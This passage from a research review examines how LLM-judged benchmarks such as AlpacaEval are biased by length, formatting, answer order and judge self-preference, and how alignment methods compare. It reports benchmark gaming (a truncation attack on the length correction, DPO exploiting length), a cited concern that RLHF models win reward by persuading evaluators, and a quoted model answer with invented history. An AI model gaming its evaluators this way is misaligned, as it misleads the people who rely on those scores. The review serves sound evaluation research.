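A developer could also try to exploit the correction, for example by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are both very good and about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Applied to GPT-4's answers, this attack produced a raw win rate of 3.7% and a controlled one of 25.9%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. The penalty cut the attack's controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely affected honest entries.

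Two simpler corrections performed worse than the regression on most tests. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the comparison answer with the win rate on shorter ones. It becomes unstable when a model has few longer or few shorter answers, and the truncation attack raised the corrected win rate by almost 41 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was less vulnerable to truncation than the regression, but more sensitive to prompts asking for brevity or detail. The regression also brought the leaderboard's ranking closer to one based on human votes.

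### When every answer is longer

The regression can separate length from quality only if the difference in length between a model's answers and GPT-4 Turbo's varies. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model always writes more than GPT-4 Turbo, there are no answers of equal length to judge, so the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

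Suppose that every answer is one standard deviation longer. The coefficients θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8 predict a 60% win rate, but so do θ = 0.41 and φ = 0. The controlled win rate is 45% with the first pair and 60% with the second, and more data of this kind would not show which pair is right. The penalty on φ pulls the fit towards the second pair, so the correction is likely to be too small for a model whose answers are always long.

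D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that this had happened in one of their own experiments. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers from a stronger model, which made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest rise among 20 training runs. On MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, its best result was a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 7.7 for the most successful run. This mismatch fits their suspicion, but no other method did better on MixEval-Hard with the same training data, so part of the gain in win rate may be real.

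They propose prompting such a model for shorter answers as well, which would supply the missing comparisons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes another option, *AdapAlpaca*, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference of similar length, so the judge's verdicts need no extrapolation.

### When length is part of the quality

A more basic objection to correcting for length is that a better model's answers may be longer because they contain more information, in which case the correction removes some real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the reasons an answer wins a comparison into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. It attributes the success of longer answers mainly to their additional information.

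Stiennon and colleagues' news results partly support this. Extra words help most when a summary is still missing something important. The feedback-trained model had learned on Reddit posts to write very short summaries. Its news summaries averaged 175 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.87 points on the seven-point quality scale. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the rise was only 0.14 points.

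The verbosity experiment is harder to interpret. Even after the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 8 points lower with the concise prompt, and Claude 2.1 scored 5 points higher with the detailed one. The concise answers may have lost useful content, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's bias towards longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers at equal length. Someone choosing a chatbot may not, since they will read its answers at whatever length it produces. The assumption is more reasonable for a researcher comparing alignment methods, because an instruction in the prompt can produce longer answers without any training.

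A paper can report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together instead of choosing between them. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) plots length-controlled win rates against average length for several methods on 200 dialogue prompts. The paper's own variants of DPO had the highest win rates, although the SFT model wrote the longest answers. The plot shows that the variants' lead did not come from writing more.

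### How the correction changes comparisons between methods

DPO seems particularly prone to lengthening answers. An output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so training can raise or lower a longer output's implicit reward through more terms. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO exploited length across a range of settings on two human-feedback datasets. Adding a length penalty raised length-corrected win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by up to 15% to 20%. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), another modified version of DPO improved on existing methods with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

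More recent comparisons can depend heavily on the choice of score. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new variant of DPO with the original at 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The variant won at 13 of them by length-controlled win rate but at only 9 by raw win rate. If the methods were equally good and the 16 results independent, the variant would win at least 13 about 1% of the time and at least 9 about 40% of the time, so the raw win rates alone give little reason to prefer it.

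Correcting for length can also shrink an improvement. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of the methods it tested raised a small model's raw AlpacaEval score, but many lowered its length-controlled score. The most successful method raised the raw score from 33% to about 36%, but the length-controlled score only from 16.4% to about 17%.

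*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO trained on GPT-4o's preferences with DPO trained on a simple rule that always picks the larger model's output. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval 2. According to the paper, this is probably because GPT-4o's labels taught the model to write more, which the benchmark's length correction then penalised.

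Other benchmarks have adopted the same idea. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes how Arena-Hard-v2, a test of harder prompts, includes relative length in the Bradley-Terry model that turns its judge's verdicts into scores. The correction doesn't change the answers or verdicts, so researchers can apply it without paying for new judgments.

### Judges that dislike length, and readers who like bold

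LLM judges differ in how they treat length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured longer answers regardless of content. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, marked down answers padded with filler but still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers overall. A length coefficient fitted to one judge's verdicts therefore can't correct another's.

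Reward models differ in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them chose a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. A model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was long and 50% when it was short. The other four, all newer, did better when the correct solution was short. One of them was right 81% of the time when it was short and 56% when it was long. Training against that model would probably make answers too short, and a researcher watching only for padding could miss this.

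People may also be more tolerant of short answers than LLM judges are, at least in mathematics. *AALC* (2025) describes a method for shortening a model's solutions. Human evaluators gave the shortened solutions a higher win rate than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o's instructions were designed to reduce length bias. The paper suggests that the win rates differed because GPT-4o prefers longer responses.

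The largest body of evidence on formatting comes from human votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 comparisons of 116 models on Compar:IA, a French site where people vote between two answers. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the model and other formatting. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. For lists, the odds were 6.6% higher, which would raise the chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points.

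On its own, list use was associated with 16.8% higher odds, so most of its apparent effect came from the bold text and other formatting that tend to accompany it. Similarly, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred outputs with lists 69% of the time and longer outputs 62% of the time, but these preferences probably overlap because a list usually makes an answer longer.

Adjusting for formatting barely changed the overall French ranking. Ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.985, although some individual models moved. The 116 models vary so much in quality that a shift of a few percentage points seldom matters. But two alignment methods applied to the same starting model are often only a few points apart, so frequent use of bold text could determine which one appears to win.

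## How well do AlpacaEval win rates track human preference now?

The length correction is worthwhile only if it brings win rates closer to human preference. To test this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Across 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards, correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers knew of no other benchmark that matched Chatbot Arena's ranking as closely.

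Researchers still rely on this result. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* to explain their choice of benchmark. But a later test showed a much weaker match.

### From 0.98 to 0.75

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's April 2025 rankings of 23 models. It mainly uses the style-controlled ranking, which adjusts the votes for length and formatting, but also gives results for the unadjusted one.

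| Benchmark | What produces the score | Correlation, style-controlled ranking | Correlation, unadjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | LLM judge | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | LLM judge | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge, on 500 harder and more technical prompts | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| IFEval | A program that checks whether answers follow specific instructions, many about format | 0.919 | 0.893 |

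With 23 models, a correlation of 0.746 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The fall from 0.98 is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the small difference between the raw and length-controlled scores could be due to chance.

Part of the drop comes from a change in the human ranking. Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024, after the original test. The length-controlled score's correlation with the unadjusted ranking is still 0.815, so the switch to style control accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.23 drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from testing stronger models, which are harder to rank. All the benchmarks in this group that use AI or human preferences matched Chatbot Arena less well than their developers originally reported, and AlpacaEval had one of the largest drops.

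The choice of models also matters, because AlpacaEval could tell strong models from weak ones but was poor at ordering the strong ones. The 23 models have a gap in the Arena ranking between 74th and 92nd place. In the published results, both AlpacaEval scores put all 16 models above the gap ahead of all seven below it. Among the 16, however, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is only about 0.4 for the raw score and 0.3 for the length-controlled one, compared with about 0.75 for Arena-Hard. The length-controlled score puts Qwen 2 72B ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, although voters ranked those two far higher. Nine of the 16 models have length-controlled scores between 44.9% and 49.2%, so sampling error alone could change their order.

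IFEval's high correlation is a reason to read all these figures cautiously. People don't choose a chatbot mainly for how well it follows formatting rules. More capable models probably follow such rules better and also give answers people prefer, so the two rankings agree. A benchmark can therefore match Chatbot Arena well by measuring general capability, without detecting what makes people prefer one answer to another.

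### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

A lower correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove that AlpacaEval has become worse at measuring quality, because Chatbot Arena has faults too. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues called it a "silver standard" and suspected that visitors judge surface features more than qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. The French voters who favoured bold text are an example. Liu and colleagues say that the site's data collection is opaque and may be biased, and that they used it because they had no better alternative. Its voters also choose to take part and write their own prompts, so they may not represent the users a developer has in mind.

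The choice of Arena ranking can change which benchmark looks best. IFEval matches the style-controlled ranking more closely than Arena-Hard does, but Arena-Hard is closer to the unadjusted one. Arena-Hard has an advantage on both rankings because its prompts come from Chatbot Arena.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

Liu and colleagues also checked whether an LLM judge still prefers the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. They took 15 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and had GPT-4o compare each with GPT-4 Turbo's answer, once in each order. GPT-4o had to name a winner without explaining its choice, and was instructed not to let the order affect its judgment. Swapping the order changed which answer it preferred in 58.3% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard.

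A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs. A higher rate requires a preference for one position, at least on many of the pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these pairs had answers too similar for an objective preference, and that on others GPT-4o was effectively guessing. AlpacaEval's default judge might do better, since it uses a different prompt and can express a near-tie as a probability close to 50%.

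Verdicts like these hide real differences. If a researcher averages over both orders, each inconsistent pair counts as half a win. A model that wins 60% of the consistent pairs then has an overall win rate of

0.417 × 60% + 0.583 × 50% = 54.2%

so a lead of 10 points over the comparison model shrinks to about 4.

AlpacaEval shows each pair in only one randomly chosen order, which adds noise. Suppose position alone decides the verdict on 58.3% of the instructions for each of two methods, and the program draws the order separately for each method. The order alone would then make the two methods' verdicts differ on about 235 of the 805 instructions. This gives the margin between them a standard error of about 15 instructions, or 1.9 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily come from the order alone. Judging every pair in both orders removes this noise but doubles the number of judgements.

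### Judges and their relatives

Randomising the order of the answers averages out a judge's bias towards the first or second one, but not its bias towards answers like its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues ran a small test for this second bias with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. All three ranked five models in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large rated GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. But the gaps between models depended on the judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by about 8 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 15 when Claude was and by 2 when Mistral was. These shifts didn't change the order because most of the models were far apart.

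Liu and colleagues found a case where the order did change. When the August 2024 version of GPT-4o judged responses to Arena-Hard's prompts, it gave the highest score to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which ranked third among the 23 models on Chatbot Arena.

In research on alignment methods, the model used as a judge has often also helped to train the model it judges. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of how much judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average bias was about 24% on that study's measure when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and about 3% to 9% when the two models belonged to the same family.

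Their own experiments show how difficult this is to avoid. They tested a method that repeatedly samples answers from the model being trained, has a stronger model rate them, and runs DPO on the resulting pairs. In the main runs, GPT-4o rated the training answers, wrote example answers of its own, judged the final model and supplied the baseline answers for that comparison. The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the gain was 62% as large. The extra gain with GPT-4o may have come from training on the judge's own preferences, or GPT-4o may have been a better annotator. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and each result comes from a single run.

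Researchers have also obtained high AlpacaEval scores with constant, uninformative outputs.

### Ranking methods is harder than ranking models

The correlations with Chatbot Arena are for finished models from many developers. These models vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easy to get, as it did in AlpacaFarm's ranking test. Even a correlation of 0.98 would be weak evidence that AlpacaEval correctly ranks versions of one base model trained with different alignment methods.

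*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) test the same methods. Both start from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the same conversations, and use the same preference dataset. Both report length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, but Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to save money. Besides DPO, the table includes SimPO, a variant that drops DPO's comparison with the SFT model, and three other methods that learn from fixed preference data.

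| Method | Llama, Yuan and colleagues | Llama, Pang and colleagues | Mistral, Yuan and colleagues | Mistral, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.7% | 6.77% | 27.3% | 4.30% |
| DPO | 24.3% | 9.37% | 22.6% | 5.14% |
| KTO | 23.6% | 4.27% | 12.9% | 5.02% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 4.25% | 13.1% | 4.04% |
| SLiC-HF | 19.8% | 5.20% | 11.6% | 4.42% |

SimPO leads on both base models in one paper and DPO leads on both in the other, so the papers disagree about whether SimPO improves on DPO. The rank correlation between the two papers is 0.6 for the Llama models and −0.1 for the Mistral ones, but five methods are too few for a precise estimate. The papers also used different models as well as different judges. Pang and colleagues tested models that SimPO's developers had released, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained their own versions.

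The low scores in the second paper are part of the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat the Mistral models' answers on nearly every instruction, which leaves few instructions to separate the methods. The five Mistral results lie within about 1 point of one another, and a win rate near 5% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

The choice of score matters just as much. Pang and colleagues' method uses DPO on clear preference pairs and SFT on doubtful ones. With Llama, it beats ordinary DPO by 20 points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate and by 5 points on the length-controlled one. On Arena-Hard, which matched human votes better in 2025, it scores lower than DPO (16.6% against 20.4%).

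### The 805 instructions in 2026

Other papers from 2026 change more of the setup. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for reasoning that covers the points on a checklist. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) uses rankings of five answers for training instead of pairs. The table gives each paper's result for its main method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Where a paper tested several versions, the table shows the highest score from the same starting point.

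| Paper | Judge | Answers to beat | Kind of win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's | Length-controlled | 34.7% |
| Pang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 Turbo's | Length-controlled | 14.4% |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | AlpacaEval 2's default | Length-controlled | 16.9% |
| Haldar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Same model's before alignment | Single win rate | 55.3% |
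| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's | Length-controlled | 45.3% |

All five use AlpacaEval's instructions, but their results can't go into one ranking, partly because the starting models also differ. Tsai and colleagues began with a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, while Haldar and colleagues began with one that had no such training. Answers from a model without that training can be easy to beat. On a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the same method won 94.8% of comparisons.

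High scores against a standard opponent are also weak evidence that a training method is better. The trained 8-billion-parameter model in Tsai and colleagues' experiments scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B. They point out that SimPO had already raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model above the 70-billion-parameter version on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, so such a result isn't in itself evidence of a better algorithm.

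Liu, Guo and colleagues did more than most to check their results. They shuffled the order of the answers, reported raw and length-controlled win rates, and showed that the final answers had hardly changed in length. They also used a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a separate set of 80 questions, where their method again beat the same training without the checklist reward for all five models they tried. On AlpacaEval, their method had the best score for every model and every kind of win rate. But for Llama 3.1 8B its length-controlled lead over the next method was 0.02 points, equivalent to about a sixth of one instruction, so counting it as a win makes the results look more consistent than they are.

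### Checking the judge against people

A second LLM judge can expose errors specific to one model, but the two judges may also share errors. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people and two small LLM judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each LLM scored every answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. The two LLMs' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.531.

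Human inconsistency can't explain the mismatch, because the average correlation between two of the raters was 0.967. Length doesn't explain it either, since controlling for length barely changed the results. The judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of about 0.6 and 0.7, and poorly on writing, at about 0.15.

This test is narrow because all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far weaker than any model researchers now compare on AlpacaEval, and both judges are much weaker than GPT-4.1. It doesn't show how much a leading model's judgments would differ from people's, but it does show that getting the same answer from a judge repeatedly doesn't establish that people would agree with it.

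### What a sound comparison would report

A paper that uses AlpacaEval to show that one alignment method beats another needs the precautions already described: a shared SFT model, similar tuning, several seeds, and answer lengths reported with both kinds of win rate. It should also give the exact versions of the judge and the comparison model. The judge should be run on every pair in both orders, and the paper should report how often the verdict changed. At least one judge should come from a model family that wasn't used to produce the training data or labels.

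The two methods should also be compared directly, which avoids wasting instructions on comparisons with a baseline that beats both. The paper should include the verdict for each instruction so that readers can calculate a paired error bar.

Finally, people should judge some of the direct comparisons. At AlpacaFarm's prices, one human judgment on each of the 805 instructions would cost $242. If those raters prefer one method's answers 55% of the time, that many judgments would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

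## What do the win rates leave out?

Human judges avoid the errors of an LLM judge, but the win rate is still a single number for one set of prompts. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons, even by people, show little about how two models differ. A win rate doesn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar text, how much its answers vary, whether they are true, or which people liked them.

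### Reddit models on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their Reddit-trained models could summarise other kinds of text by giving them news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. A win rate would have been hard to interpret, because the Reddit models' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. Labellers instead rated each summary from 1 to 7 on the same four qualities as before.

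| Source of summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |

The first four rows are models with 6.7 billion parameters. Training on human feedback about Reddit summaries raised the score on news by 0.84 points over supervised training on Reddit, and brought it within 0.15 points of the model trained on news. Supervised training on Reddit produced slightly worse news summaries than showing the pretrained model some examples.

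Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the feedback-trained model would have scored even higher with longer summaries. If its score kept rising with length at the observed rate, it would reach about 6.5 at the length of the references, well above T5's score. But that length is more than four standard deviations above the model's average length, so the data can't support the prediction.

The reference summaries were also a weak standard. The researchers examined 143 comparisons between a reference and the article's first three sentences. Labellers had rated the first three sentences at least 3 points higher in 20 of them. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. News sites had published the references as "highlights", often for readers who had already seen the headline.

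### Testing on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 on both tasks. For summarisation, they trained LLaMA 7B on the TL;DR data and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took the models that Dubois and colleagues had released and tested them on three sets of prompts: new instructions generated the same way as the training data, AlpacaFarm's 805 evaluation instructions, and instructions with several steps that often build on one another. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference.

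On summaries, best-of-16 beat PPO and PPO beat SFT, for both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on the unfamiliar news text, by similar amounts, so PPO kept its advantage over SFT but didn't reduce the drop. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news, where people also agree less often. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model gave it worse summaries to choose from.

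PPO did best on all three sets of instructions. The methods' performance fell by similar amounts from the familiar instructions to AlpacaFarm's, but on the multi-step ones PPO's fell much less than SFT's. In direct comparisons, PPO's and best-of-16's win rates over SFT were about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaFarm's instructions than on the familiar ones, a difference that the win rates against the reference didn't show.

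The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalises better than SFT, especially when the test prompts differ greatly from the training data, but its discussion section describes the results as mixed when performance on familiar prompts is included. The strongest evidence for better generalisation comes from one set of multi-step instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO's longer answers may have raised its scores there, either because they completed more of the steps or because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher.

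PPO's advantage may also depend on how narrow the SFT examples were. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training prompts varied and the examples included reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT can enable it to solve unfamiliar problems if the required methods appear often enough in the training data. Neither paper studies preference training, but AlpacaFarm's SFT model learned from only 10,000 examples, and a broader set might have reduced PPO's advantage.

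### Sixteen answers to the same prompt

These benchmarks usually score one output per prompt, so their win rates don't show whether a model always gives the same good answer or can give several different ones. The difference matters to someone who wants several ideas for a story, or who plans to generate many solutions and keep the best.

Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts at temperature 1. They measured variety in wording, meaning, and logic (how often sentences contradict or imply one another). PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than SFT's, but hardly differed in logical variety. PPO's summaries of different posts were also more alike than SFT's, though by a smaller amount. Best-of-16, which also uses a reward model, didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so using a reward model can't fully explain that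 effect.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered performance and made the summaries of each post even less varied, although the penalty keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

The evidence for AlpacaFarm's models is weaker. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety and suspected that their measures didn't suit long answers. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, report that the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.24 after SFT to 0.18 after PPO. But longer answers tend to repeat more word sequences, so length could account for the fall. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that variety in meaning fell too, but on their own measure the average similarity between outputs dropped from 0.09 to 0.07, which would mean slightly more variety after PPO.

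*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion parameters. Its 15 tasks included TL;DR and Alpaca instructions. The Think version learned from step-by-step reasoning by two other models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety in meaning, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

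| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left by then. So the same method can look harmful or harmless depending on the data used before it. The two versions aren't independent, though, since Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded answers that a program could check, so its results don't show what PPO does with a reward model trained on preferences.

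Win rates don't measure how varied a model's outputs are. On story prompts, an LLM judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models to the pretrained model more than 97% of the time, but variety in meaning fell by 63%. The pretrained model's 16 stories were about as varied as seven completely different ones, compared with two or three for the final models.

A model becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, so not all lost variety is worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the test of following specific instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-trained models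 keep more variety among their high-quality outputs.

### "Who made Berlin?"

Dubois and colleagues publish three answers to this question. The SFT model's answer was that the German people made the city, which is unhelpful but not clearly false.

The PPO model trained on crowdworkers' labels wrote a mostly sound paragraph on Berlin's history. It covers the medieval trading post, the damage in the Thirty Years' War and the rebuilding under the Hohenzollern dynasty. But it credits the city's growth in the 19th century to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was Germany's chancellor and never Berlin's mayor.

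The PPO model trained on simulated labels did much worse. Its answer begins with the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arriving around 2300 BC, then describes the Romans conquering the city and renaming it "Berlinium". The tribes are invented, apparently from names in the Book of Genesis, and the Romans never conquered Berlin, which dates from the Middle Ages. The answer ends by calling Berlin Germany's third-largest city, but the population it gives, over 3.7 million, would make it the largest.

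Each PPO model had a win rate about 10 points higher than SFT's when judged by the kind of annotator that supplied its training labels. Dubois and colleagues don't report which answer annotators preferred for this question, so the example doesn't show that anyone was fooled. They do say that the models still invented facts after preference training, and that they couldn't tell whether the models had become more faithful or knowledgeable.

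The SFT model also produced made-up claims, such as that nearly 100 million black holes are known to exist. PPO may not have made individual claims less reliable, but longer answers contain more claims and so more chances for error. Checking every claim in a sample of answers from each model would show whether the error rate per claim had changed.

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had little time for such checks. They were paid $0.25 per pair and earned a median of $21 an hour, which implies that they took about 43 seconds to read the instruction and both answers and choose one. The guidelines did mention accuracy, and gave the example of an answer that names the wrong US president. Most people could spot that error immediately, but many would need to look up less familiar facts, such as who governed Berlin in the 19th century.

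TL;DR labellers could more easily notice errors because they could see the original post. The larger reward model trained on their labels could also detect some serious mistakes. It scored summaries higher than versions with the people's roles swapped about 97% of the time.

Even when labellers notice an error, they may still prefer the summary that contains it. Their instructions gave more weight to clarity and to capturing the essence of the post than to accuracy. In one post, a woman whose mother had left her worried that she would cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it also covered her worries about the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offence. Labellers preferred the inaccurate summary by four votes to three. Stiennon and colleagues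 picked this example from ten disputed comparisons to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often inaccurate summaries win.

Training could also make errors harder to notice. Xu and Zubiaga, citing a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, raise the concern that human feedback makes a model's errors worse, because the model can get higher rewards by persuading its evaluators. Neither benchmark measures this. A test of this would use questions with known answers and count how often people approve wrong answers before and after training.

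### Short posts and simple requests

TL;DR posts are at most 512 tokens long, and most are about relationships. The training set has only 114 posts about cooking and 283 from a forum for medical questions. AlpacaFarm covers many more subjects, but each test consists of one instruction and one answer of up to 300 tokens, and the instructions are mostly simple.

Current models do many things that neither benchmark tests, such as reading very long documents, interpreting images, holding extended conversations, searching for information, running programs and correcting their own mistakes during a long task. Even the small Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied can take in 65,000 tokens, and the Instruct version's training included tool calls and multi-turn conversations. A method that improves single answers could raise win rates on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm even if it made a model worse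 at recovering from an error twenty steps into a project.

Simple prompts can also make a method look less useful than it is. In Kirk and colleagues' study, PPO's advantage over SFT was clearest on multi-step instructions, which AlpacaFarm's evaluation set largely lacks. If a task has a checkable result, such as a program that must pass tests, it is better to measure success directly than to ask which answer people prefer.

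### Whose preferences count?

Roughly 80 people labelled TL;DR summaries, and 21 of them answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Among those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 62% of the respondents were women, about 85% had a university degree, and none was 60 or older. The labellers who didn't answer may have been quite different.

Both projects also favoured annotators who agreed with the researchers, which can exclude people with different tastes as well as careless workers. Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly clear what makes a good summary. But where people may disagree about the right behaviour, they advise against treating researchers' labels as the standard and say the groups a model affects should help define good behaviour.

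Training on a single reward can make a model nearly always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority prefers. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. If each label comes from a randomly chosen user, blunt advice wins 60% of comparisons. It would also win 60% if every user were undecided and chose blunt advice 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same difference in score, log(0.6/0.4), in both cases.

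Now suppose that the SFT model gives each kind of advice half the time. With Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, PPO's ideal solution makes blunt advice more likely than gentle advice by a factor of

(0.6/0.4)^(1/0.05) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

Against a comparison model that always gives gentle advice, the win rate rises from 55% to 60%. This small overall improvement does not show that the 40% who want gentle advice used to get it half the time and now almost never do. Actual training may stop well short of this ideal, but Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a single reward can make majority preferences almost completely dominant.

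Majority votes hide the minority's preference in a similar way. In this example, the majority of three randomly chosen users would favour blunt advice 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. Collecting more votes helps when people disagree because of careless mistakes, but here it makes a lasting difference between two groups look like agreement.

AlpacaFarm's random flips don't reproduce this kind of disagreement, because each flip is independent of the others, while a person who dislikes blunt advice will probably dislike it every time. Two of the 13 simulated annotators have consistent but opposite preferences about length, which largely cancel out because the reward model learns one score from the whole pool.

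Repeatedly sampling one trained model is unlikely to produce a realistic range of opinions either. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 had lost 78% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

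Prompting a model to play different people, as Sprejer and colleagues did, might work better. Checking the results would require labels from several real groups. The simulated groups would have to disagree on the same questions and in the same direction as the real ones, not just at the same overall rate, which is what AlpacaFarm tried to match.
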